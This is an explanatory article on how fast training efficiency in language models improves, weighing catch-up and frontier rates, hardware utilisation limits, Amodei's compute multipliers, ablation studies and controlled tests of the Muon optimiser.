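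Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are a further complication because they use more computation each time they run. To check his results, Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the training computation, which is close to his 60× trend. But higher running costs offset some of this saving, because the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests and, by his estimate, cost about eleven times as much to run on them.

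Prices, which include running costs, suggest slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models with public parameters, however, better algorithms account for only about 3× a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices. Scher treats price trends as weak evidence that the rate is below his own estimates, because training and running efficiency don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

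### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher estimates *catch-up progress*, the fall in the computation needed to repeat what some model has already done. *Frontier progress* is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of computation. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well the old methods would have worked with far more computation, and usually nobody tried that.

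There are good reasons for catch-up to be faster. A follower can train on the leading model's outputs (distillation), knows the result is possible, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The leader may also have used far more computation than necessary to be first. Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. As Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay, it can reduce the computation needed to reach an existing capability, but it doesn't let a developer who has already trained with 10²⁵ FLOP get further with the same amount. On the other hand, if extra computation brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, a better algorithm could save an enormous amount of computation there. Scher is unsure how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

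A rough calculation suggests that 60× a year cannot be the rate of efficiency gain at the frontier. In the equation C = k ln F + b, capability rises each year by k × (ln of the growth in computation + ln of the efficiency gain). *From AGI to ASI* puts growth in the largest training runs at about 4× a year. With k at 0.168, an efficiency gain of 60× would raise capability by 0.92 units a year, but the best models gained only 0.55. To match that with a 60× gain, k would have to be about 0.10, lower than in any of the Llama families. A gain of 6× would raise capability by 0.53 units, close to the observed figure, but the 6× estimate comes from the same capability scores, so the match is not independent support.

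The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting when a small group could train a model as capable as today's best. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites catch-up rates of 3× to 60× a year and considers how they would affect rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. As dangerous capabilities require less computation, regulators must keep lowering the threshold, and eventually developers could use clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A thousandfold fall in the computation needed would take 6.3 years at 3× a year and 1.7 years at 60×.

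Forecasting how capable the best models will become, or how quickly AI could improve itself with a fixed stock of chips, requires the frontier rate rather than the catch-up rate. Multiplying the computation of the largest runs by a catch-up factor would overstate the leaders' progress, because it would include efficiency gains that depend on having a leader to copy.

The capability of the best models has not clearly grown at a constant pace either. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one break to it, and the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This is only suggestive, because their test also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. More computation, as well as better algorithms, can also raise capability.

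### Comparisons that hold more fixed

In his Epoch AI essay, Ho compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 instead of fitting a line through records. He uses the relationship between pretraining computation and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much computation GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result is an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over the five years between the two models. The later models used to establish that relationship had better algorithms as well as more computation, which probably biases the estimate somewhat low. However, gpt-oss-20b could have learned from a larger model's outputs, which may bias it high.

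Ho's overall guess of 10× a year (range 2× to 50×) is higher because it also includes post-training. He holds the number loosely and says it might change from day to day.

Newer work gives some reason to expect the lower part of that range, at least for pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. They fitted this boundary to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of what they expected, so the best score for a given amount of computation had barely moved. In mathematical reasoning, the best score kept rising. These results are hard to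 reconcile with one fast rate for every capability, though a boundary can also look stable because a benchmark has little room left for higher scores.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which every record is fully documented. Entrants try to train a small language model, of about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips, using a fixed training text. Because the baseline resembles GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, Gundlach treats the contest as a measure of progress since then. He estimates that the computation needed fell about thirtyfold over seven years, or 1.6× a year. Including a very uncertain tenfold gain from better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2× a year.

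The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. The contest began only in 2024, and the same thirtyfold gain over two years would be more than 5× a year. Measuring from 2019 seems fairer, because entrants could use methods that other researchers had developed since then. Gundlach also warns that some of the winning tricks work only for this contest or at this model size, while a small model cannot show gains that appear only in large training runs. He expects progress on the contest to stop eventually, though perhaps not before several more tenfold improvements.

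## Hardware-specific optimisations and their ceiling

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun can win by using a method that needs less computation or by making the same eight chips do the same computation faster. Changes of the second kind are hardware-specific optimisations, and the ceiling argument applies only to them.

### How the main optimisations work

AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, can multiply numbers much faster than they fetch them. Each chip has a little fast memory beside its arithmetic circuits and a much larger but slower main memory. Utilisation falls when the circuits wait for data from main memory or another chip, and most optimisations reduce this waiting.

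*Attention*, the step in which a Transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another, can leave the chip waiting for data to move to and from memory. The chip calculates a score for every pair of tokens. A passage of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million pairs, and their scores take up 134 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. A large Transformer repeats this many times in every layer. A simple program writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes and reads the table again. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, processes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. It finishes each block before starting the next and keeps running totals, so it never writes out the full table. The result is the same apart from rounding. The chip recalculates some scores later instead of storing them, which adds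 slightly to the arithmetic, but it still finishes sooner.

Another way to save time is to use shorter numbers. If each number has half as many bits, a chip can fetch twice as many in the same time and needs smaller circuits to multiply them. Chip makers can therefore roughly double the peak rate each time they halve the precision, but a chip without circuits designed for the shorter format gains little arithmetic speed. Shorter formats also increase rounding error. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values and an 8-bit format only 256, so small adjustments to a parameter may be lost. Developers therefore keep the sums most sensitive to rounding in longer formats. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, Meta's engineers measured utilisation against the chips' 16-bit peak but added up the adjustments to the model in 32 bits.

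The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the work across many, usually in several ways at once. In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, and the groups then combine their adjustments to the model. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the multiplications within a layer. In *pipeline parallelism*, each chip holds different layers and passes its results to the next.

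All three make chips wait for one another, and much of the engineering goes into reducing the wait. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, divided each layer so that the chips had to combine their results only twice on the way forward through it and twice on the way back. In a pipeline, the later chips have nothing to do until the first results arrive. If P chips form the pipeline, each holds V separate groups of layers, and the developers cut each batch of examples into M pieces, then

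idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

With 8 chips, 32 pieces and one group of layers per chip, the idle time is 22% of the working time. Giving each chip four smaller groups cuts it to 5.5%, though the chips have to exchange results more often.

Splitting the work of training more finely eventually stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, explain this using the matrix multiplications that make up most of training. When a chip multiplies an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix, the arithmetic grows with I × J × K, while the data it moves grows with IK + KJ + IJ. Halving all three dimensions cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each operation needs twice as much data movement.

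### Why speeding up one step gives less overall

Suppose a step takes a share p of the running time and an optimisation makes it s times faster. The whole run speeds up by

overall gain = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If attention took 30% of a run's time and becomes three times faster, the run takes 70% + 10% = 80% as long as before, a gain of 1.25×. Even if attention took no time, the gain would be only 1.43×. Tripling the speed of another step that took 20% of the original time would raise the total gain to 1.5×, not the 9× that comes from multiplying the two speedups.

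Byrnes notes that FlashAttention apparently made some complete training setups about three times faster. If that speedup came from attention alone, attention must have taken more than two-thirds of the training time beforehand. Setups where it took less of the time benefited less.

In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much a series of changes improved a later version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, which was already well tuned. On 256 GPUs, the changes raised utilisation from 47.7% to 65.3%, a gain of 1.37×. Doing arithmetic while data was in transit added 6.2 percentage points, and more efficient routines, including a newer version of FlashAttention, added 1.7.

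Nearly half of the improvement, 8.6 of the 17.6 points, came from changes to the model or its training procedure. Jiang and colleagues ran two parts of each layer in parallel, restricted attention to nearby tokens, and adopted an update rule that tolerates larger batches. These changes were meant to keep the chips busy, but they are not purely hardware-specific because they affect what the model computes. In tests on a smaller model, they left the loss about the same.

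### Byrnes's ceiling argument

In the second version of his post, from February 2026, Byrnes accepts that engineers will never run out of optimisations, because chips and training setups keep changing. But he argues that with the method and hardware fixed, optimisations cannot bring a tenfold gain after two years, a hundredfold after four and a thousandfold after six. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

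These two limits give a rough upper bound. For a run that starts at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers:

- Raising utilisation to 100% gives 100/40 = 2.5×.
- Going from 16 bits to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 gives at most 2⁴ = 16×, if speed doubles with each halving of precision.
- Together they give 2.5 × 16 = 40×.

Growth of 3× a year would use up a factor of 40 in about 3.4 years (ln 40 / ln 3). The exact position of the ceiling makes little difference, because a ceiling twice as high would add less than eight months.

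The bound is also generous, since it assumes perfect utilisation and a model that learns as well with one-bit arithmetic. Reaching 60% utilisation with 4-bit numbers would give 6×, enough for about 20 months. Reducing downtime would add little. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so removing every interruption would have added at most 11% more useful training time.

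Brian made a similar argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the release of GPT-4. He compared replacing automatically generated code with code written for a particular chip to removing a wasteful step between a power station and its customers, which can be done only once. He thought the easy gains had already been made. He also concluded that AI progress in general was slowing or about to slow, but later results have not borne this out, as one source of gains can be exhausted while others continue.

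The ceiling matters for estimates of algorithmic efficiency based on money or time, where a faster program counts as progress. Hernandez and Brown's operation counts and Ho and colleagues' equation do not account for how busy the chips were, so the ceiling argument does not apply to them. Byrnes agrees about the equation, and separately objects to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

### Utilisation from 2019 to 2025

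The first version of Byrnes's post put the gain from optimisations at up to 20×. A commenter replied that about 2× was more realistic, and listed five utilisation figures from 2019 to 2025, all between 30% and 55%. He added that an AI model had written most of his comment, so the figures are worth checking against the original publications.

The usual measure, *model FLOPs utilisation*, counts only the arithmetic that the model needs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs, but that figure includes arithmetic the chips repeated to save memory. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* converts it to a model FLOPs utilisation of 39% and lists several other runs. For Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives only a speed, 390 trillion operations a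 second per GPU, so the percentages in the last row are calculated from that speed and the peak rates of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Training run or test | Chips | Utilisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 | 30% | Shoeybi and colleagues |
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 512 | about 23% | Shoeybi and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 2020 | not given | 21% | Google |
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | 3,072 | 39% | Google |
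| Gopher, 2021 | 4,096 | 32% | Google |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 | 46% | Google |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 | 55% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 2024 | about 8,000 to 16,000 | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% of 16-bit peak, 20% of 8-bit peak | Meta |

The commenter's list is sound, with two qualifications. His 2019 figure of 30% of peak comes from a single GPU. On 512 GPUs, each chip ran at 76% of that speed, or about 23% of its peak. Compared with that 23%, Llama 3's 41% on about 16,000 GPUs is a 1.8× gain, and MegaScale's 55% is a 2.4× gain. Over five years, these work out to 12% and 19% a year, so "about 2×" fairly describes the whole period. PaLM and MegaScale also used modified layers, which slightly inflates their figures.

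The commenter's 39% utilisation figure for Llama 4 Behemoth also needs qualifying. It is measured against the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, but Meta trained the model with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Against that peak, utilisation was about 20%, and each GPU did roughly as many operations per second as in the 16-bit Llama 3 runs. The comparison with Llama 3 is imperfect, because the cluster was about twice as large and Behemoth uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. Still, halving the precision does not guarantee a doubling of speed, and the 16× in the bound depends on four such doublings.

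The 2× and 20× figures describe different things, as Byrnes made clearer when he rewrote the post. The commenter's 2× is the change in utilisation in large runs as developers moved to newer chips and bigger clusters. Byrnes's 20× is a guess at what engineers could gain on fixed hardware if they started from a careless first version of the code. He thinks the remaining improvement might be 3× after many months of work, once the easy gains are gone. For code to become 20 times faster and end at 55% utilisation without a change of precision, it must have started below 3%, far lower than any of the large runs in the table.

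Byrnes's estimate for a real case is close to the commenter's. Nanochat, a small open-source project, matched GPT-2 in early 2026 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. In his rough breakdown of that 600-fold saving, a factor of 2.5 comes from optimisations and the rest from cheaper hardware, better learning methods and better data.

The speedup from optimising code depends heavily on how inefficient the code was to begin with. In one test, Anthropic asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster, and the speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. This is good evidence that AI models have become much better at optimising code. But unless the newer models also changed the calculation or its precision, the original code must have used less than 2% of the hardware's peak rate. A developer whose training run already reaches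 40% of that rate could gain at most 2.5× without such changes.

### New chips and larger clusters

In practice, hardware and training setups keep changing, and each change creates new room for optimisation. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on clusters of different sizes. When they increased the cluster from 128 to 2,048 H100s, each GPU processed 37% less text per second because it spent more time waiting for data from the others. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did only about ten times as much work, while the power each one used fell by 6%. Recovering the lost throughput would make the larger cluster 1.6 times faster.

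Better software reduces the loss but does not remove it. With the batch size held constant, MegaScale's utilisation fell from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288, and that of the older Megatron-LM software from 48.7% to 41.2%. New chips also create opportunities for optimisation, because they support shorter number formats and do arithmetic faster than memory and networks can supply the data. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that faster arithmetic alone would now speed up training only marginally.

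Byrnes accepts all this, but argues that the recovered speed already counts as hardware or computation. Suppose a company buys a larger cluster of newer chips, and its engineers work hard for a year to get utilisation back to where it was. An outside observer would record a large increase in computation and no algorithmic progress. The engineers' work let the new chips deliver what the observer had already assumed they would. The table fits this account, since the clusters in it grew from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands between 2019 and 2025, while utilisation only roughly doubled.

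Forecasts of computation therefore depend on optimisation more than forecasters usually acknowledge. Anyone who expects sixteen times as many chips to do sixteen times as much work assumes that engineers will overcome the kind of loss Fernandez and colleagues measured. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect this to become harder. In their theoretical model of a three-month training run, data movement begins to lower utilisation significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and communication delays make runs above about 10³¹ FLOP impossible. At 2024's growth rate, developers would reach those sizes after roughly three and seven years. Better connections between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times larger. Beyond that, developers would have to change the learning method, for instance by using much larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. Testing these figures directly would require millions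 of GPUs.

Byrnes's reply works less well when the training method is new. For Llama 4, Meta rebuilt its software for reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good answers. The new version let different models run on separate GPUs without waiting for one another, and Meta reported that training became about ten times more efficient than with previous generations. Tracking only the number and speed of Meta's chips would have missed most of that gain. It is still a single gain with its own ceiling, and whether a series of such gains could sustain an exponential depends on their frequency and size.

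### Amodei's compute multipliers

Byrnes's main target is a 2025 passage by Dario Amodei, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes at length. Amodei uses "compute multiplier" for an innovation that gives the same performance for less money. A 2× multiplier, for example, cuts the cost of reaching a given score on a coding test from $10 million to $5 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. These innovations include changes to the model and better ways of running it on the hardware. Amodei mentions Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which came from his former team, and guesses that the rate is now about 4×.

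A gain of 4× a year for seven years would total about 16,000×. Byrnes accepts that the passage may be claiming only 3,000×, or 3.1× a year, but he finds even that implausible. He thinks better learning methods have contributed perhaps 10× since the Transformer. Multiplying this by the full 40× from the bound gives only 400×, and multiplying it by a more realistic 2.5× from optimisation gives 25×. Better data and methods for handling long texts could fill some of the gap, but Byrnes suspects much of it comes from counting the same gain twice.

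He gives two hypothetical examples. In one, Anthropic trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers get it back to 60%, which Amodei counts as a 1.5× multiplier. If the company had doubled its chips, it would now have twice the computation it started with, but multiplying that by 1.5 would give three times as much. Repeating this mistake every year for five years would create an apparent algorithmic gain of 7.6×, even though utilisation was still 60%.

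In the other example, Anthropic buys chips that support a shorter number format, and its staff adapt the training method to use it. The price of training falls by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might count this as algorithmic progress, while a forecaster who tracks chip prices would record it as better hardware. Anyone who multiplied the two trends would count the gain twice and get 1.69×.

Whether Amodei has made either mistake depends on what his 4× measures. His example is in dollars, and he says that new hardware has the same effect as an algorithmic improvement. He also points out that the older estimate of 1.68× left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that his 4× may include them. If it does, the 1.3× in the second example belongs in his figure, and a forecaster would make the mistake by multiplying that figure by a separate trend in chip prices. Byrnes cites an estimate that computation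 per dollar improves by 30% a year. Dividing 4× by that 1.3× would leave about 3.1×. The first example is a mistake even in dollars, because the company pays as much per useful operation at the end as it did at the beginning.

Some commenters also defended Amodei by saying that his multipliers obviously included better training data, and one quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who had understood them that way. Byrnes doubts that this fits Amodei's wording. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as today's rate, not as an average since 2018, and that the number of researchers has grown. Byrnes replied that easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. He also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone.

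The point about today's rate greatly affects the total. If progress ran at 1.68× a year until 2020 and then accelerated smoothly to 4× by 2025, the gain over seven years would be about 330×, a ninth of the 3,000× that Byrnes finds hard to believe. Better data and learning methods could plausibly explain much of the 330× without double counting. But this would not be a steady exponential either, because the annual rate would have more than doubled in five years.

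## How much individual algorithmic changes contribute

Byrnes's doubts about Amodei's figure depend on his guess that better learning methods have contributed only about 10× since the Transformer. Researchers can check such a guess by measuring the methods one at a time. In an *ablation*, they remove one component of a modern training method or replace it with its older equivalent, retrain the model, and measure how many times more computation it needs to reach the same loss. That factor is the component's compute-equivalent gain. Because everything else stays fixed, an ablation avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described. But every test requires new training runs, so most ablations use small models.

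### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues (ICML 2026) ablated a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version on C4, a public collection of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, and tried at least three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

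| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (how a unit responds to its input) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation (rescaling numbers inside the model) | After each step of a layer | Before each step | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
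| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | Under 1.05× |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

None of these changes gave as much as a 2× gain, and even the larger gains depend on details of the comparison. For example, recent work has narrowed the gap between SGD and AdamW for Transformers, which researchers long thought was large, by choosing better settings for SGD.

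The runs were also tiny. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. A Transformer needs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, about ten million times less than a large run used in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found little sign that these particular gains change with scale, although the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does grow.

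### Why separate gains do not simply multiply

Researchers usually assume that efficiency gains multiply, so that a 2× gain and a 3× gain together give 6×. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues reverted a modern Transformer's activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule together, which produced something close to the Transformer of 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM to the older Transformer, multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

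They suggest that the components of a modern method suit one another, and compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Suppose a modern method needs 100 units of computation, 150 with an older version of component A, and 180 with an older version of component B. The separate gains of 1.5× and 1.8× multiply to 2.7×. If the method needs only 200 units with both older versions, the combined gain is 2×. Multiplying the separate gains overstates it because each includes the extra computation caused by mismatched components.

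The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are measured. Where they could, Gundlach and colleagues took the combined gains from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but most of the separate gains came from training runs at one size. They report in a footnote that single-size runs would give 2.7× instead of 1.33× for the four changes together, and 5.9× instead of 7.9× over the LSTM. By that measure, the four changes fall about a quarter short of the predicted 3.55×, rather than almost two-thirds short. The same runs imply a prediction of about 7.8× over the LSTM, compared with the measured 5.9×. The gains still don't fully multiply, but comparing 21.7× with 7.9× probably exaggerates the shortfall.

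Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked in the opposite direction, adding newer components to a basic version of GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps each, far short of full training. They defined the gain as the number of steps the basic version took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the changed version took to reach that loss.

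| Change added | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |

Here the gains nearly multiplied: the product of the three separate gains is 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, only 5 to 7% more than the measured gains. The amount of overlap therefore seems to depend on the components and on the method researchers add them to. The experiments are also noisy. FlashAttention affects only speed, so its 1.06× gain in the smaller model is probably chance. In the larger model, both sparse and multi-query attention reached a lower loss than the basic version, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1×.

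Sanderson and colleagues also calculated gains from earlier publications:

- 20× to 50× for the Transformer
- 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token
- 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention
- 1.7× for rotary encoding
- 1.67× for layer normalisation

They don't multiply these figures. The product would be between 1,900× and 11,000×, but its apparent closeness to Ho and colleagues' 22,000× would mean little, because each figure compares a new method with a different baseline, often on a different task. The 11× for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differed in many other ways and were trained on different chips. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed other comparisons and put the gain from mixture-of-experts at no more than 2×. Multiplying published gains compounds any exaggeration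 from weak baselines and counts any overlap between the changes more than once.

Gundlach and colleagues also multiply gains together to get their own total for small models, combining the measured 7.9× with rough figures for mixture-of-experts, better data and better *tokenisers* (programs that split text into tokens) to reach about 76×. If these gains overlap too, 76× is more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, 22,000× is about 290 times larger, and they attribute most of the difference to gains that grow with scale.

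Amodei's compute multipliers may also overlap, so his list does not necessarily imply a very large total gain. Byrnes argues that three multipliers of 10× would alone give 1,000×, but a company could find all three and gain much less if they overlap.

### Byrnes's estimate and the untested changes

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, gives 10× as a rough upper limit on the efficiency gain from changes to the core learning method since 2018. This excludes the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between parameters and data. A 10× gain over that period is about 30% a year, which corresponds to a halving time of more than two and a half years. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of eight months.

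Byrnes gets his estimate of about 10× by multiplying 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered, and 2× for changes they left out. At the upper end, the product is 9×. The 2× for omitted changes is a guess. Byrnes raised his overall estimate from 3–5× to 10× after readers objected to the first version of his post.

Better tokenisation is one of the smaller changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of up to 1.68×, but treat it as highly uncertain. Byrnes thinks it comes from comparing good practice with an obviously bad choice, a tokeniser built from English text but used on several languages. Nanochat's tokeniser compresses text only 0 to 15% better than GPT-2's, depending on the kind of text.

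Byrnes's limit is well below the thirtyfold gain over seven years that Gundlach estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun. Tricks that work only in that contest may explain part of the difference. Better data cannot explain any of it, because entrants trained on a fixed dataset.

The commenter who listed the utilisation figures also challenged this part of the argument. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, he wrote that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. He named fifteen from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, including:

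- *multi-head latent attention*, which compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens
- *fine-grained mixture-of-experts*, which in one version chooses 8 small networks for each token from a set of 256
- *Muon*, a newer optimiser, which he credited with a gain of about 2×

One of the paper's authors replied that they knew about latent attention, Muon, long-context methods and reinforcement learning, and considered them important. Their study, like Ho and colleagues', stops in the first half of 2023, so it leaves these changes out by design. This is a fair defence of the study, but not of Byrnes's estimate, which runs to 2026. Still, the list is weak evidence against him, because Muon is the only item with a stated gain and several of the others concern training data or post-training, which he counts separately.

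The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the computation that two model families from 2023 needed. He found no published algorithm that explained the difference. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, and that unpublished methods or better settings might also explain it. Because Gopher was the oldest of the three, the case is better evidence of differences between laboratories than of progress over time.

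### Controlled tests of Muon

AdamW, the standard optimiser for most of the past decade, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon and repeats the claim of a 2× gain. *Muon* (2025), which tests the optimiser together with latent attention and mixture-of-experts, also finds that it needs 48 to 52% of AdamW's computation.

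Tests with more careful tuning have found smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had compared new optimisers with a version of AdamW that used settings from GPT-3. Changing just the learning rate in those settings made a small model train up to twice as fast, enough to account for an apparent 2× gain from a new optimiser. No alternative trained more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and Muon's advantage fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to these results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

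Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute such declines mainly to settings that don't carry over from small models to large ones. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, as models grow. Muon's gain stayed near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but quickly disappeared with the wrong ones. They also show that small tuning errors matter so much because a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computation if the loss falls with computation raised to the power 0.05.

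Other estimates fall in a similar range. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% less text than AdamW to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.1× to 1.2×. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports gains of 1.55× for Muon and 2.01× for a modified version.

The measured gains from later refinements also depend on tuning. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared Muon with a version that used a different form of weight decay. The modified version appeared 1.52× more efficient when both used the same settings, but only 1.03× once Xin had tuned each of them. The remaining advantage was real and grew with model size, but anyone multiplying published gains would have used the 1.52× figure.

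Saving computation may not save time either. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the optimisers on small models and found that Muon did better in every comparison with equal data. On language models, AdamW still did better for a given training time, because a standard version of Muon spent more than half of that time calculating its adjustments. This overhead matters much less in larger runs with efficient code, where Wen and colleagues put it at under 10%.

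A reasonable reading of these tests is that Muon gives a gain of 1.1× to 1.5× for models of up to about a billion parameters. This is less than the commenter claimed, but it makes Byrnes's allowance of 2× for all untested changes look tight. A gain of 1.4× from Muon would take up about half of that allowance, since two such gains multiply to 1.96×.

### Stability and long context

Developers also value changes for reasons that a comparison at fixed loss doesn't capture. In a comment in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, a co-author of the Gundlach paper stresses that their measure uses loss rather than performance on practical tasks, and misses many important innovations.

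One of these benefits is stability. The loss sometimes jumps during training, and developers may have to go back to an earlier saved version or start again. An ablation compares runs that succeeded, so it doesn't count the computation that a more reliable method saves by avoiding failures. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules make training more reliable even though their measured gains are small. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 examples, a problem that the 1.67× gain for AdamW does not reflect.

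Muon may be more valuable for its stability than for the computation it saves. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of Portuguese language models, reports a trial on about 25 billion tokens in which a measure of how sharply the gradient's size changed between steps was 0.077 with Muon and 0.191 with AdamW alone. The developers of Kimi K2 used a modified version of Muon and reported no sudden jumps in loss over 15.5 trillion tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon could train a 30-billion-parameter model with batches two to three times as large as those in the original AdamW run, while AdamW became unstable as batches grew. Larger batches let developers spread a run over more chips and can ease the limits on communication between them.

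The benefit of a longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is harder to express as an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, so their tests could show little of a method's benefit for long documents, and they expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on passage length. In a passage of n tokens, sparse attention has each token attend to only about √n others, which cuts the number of pairs from about n² to about n√n. That is about an 11-fold reduction for 128 tokens but a 360-fold reduction for 131,000. Attention is also a small share of the total computation for short passages, so reducing it there saves little overall.

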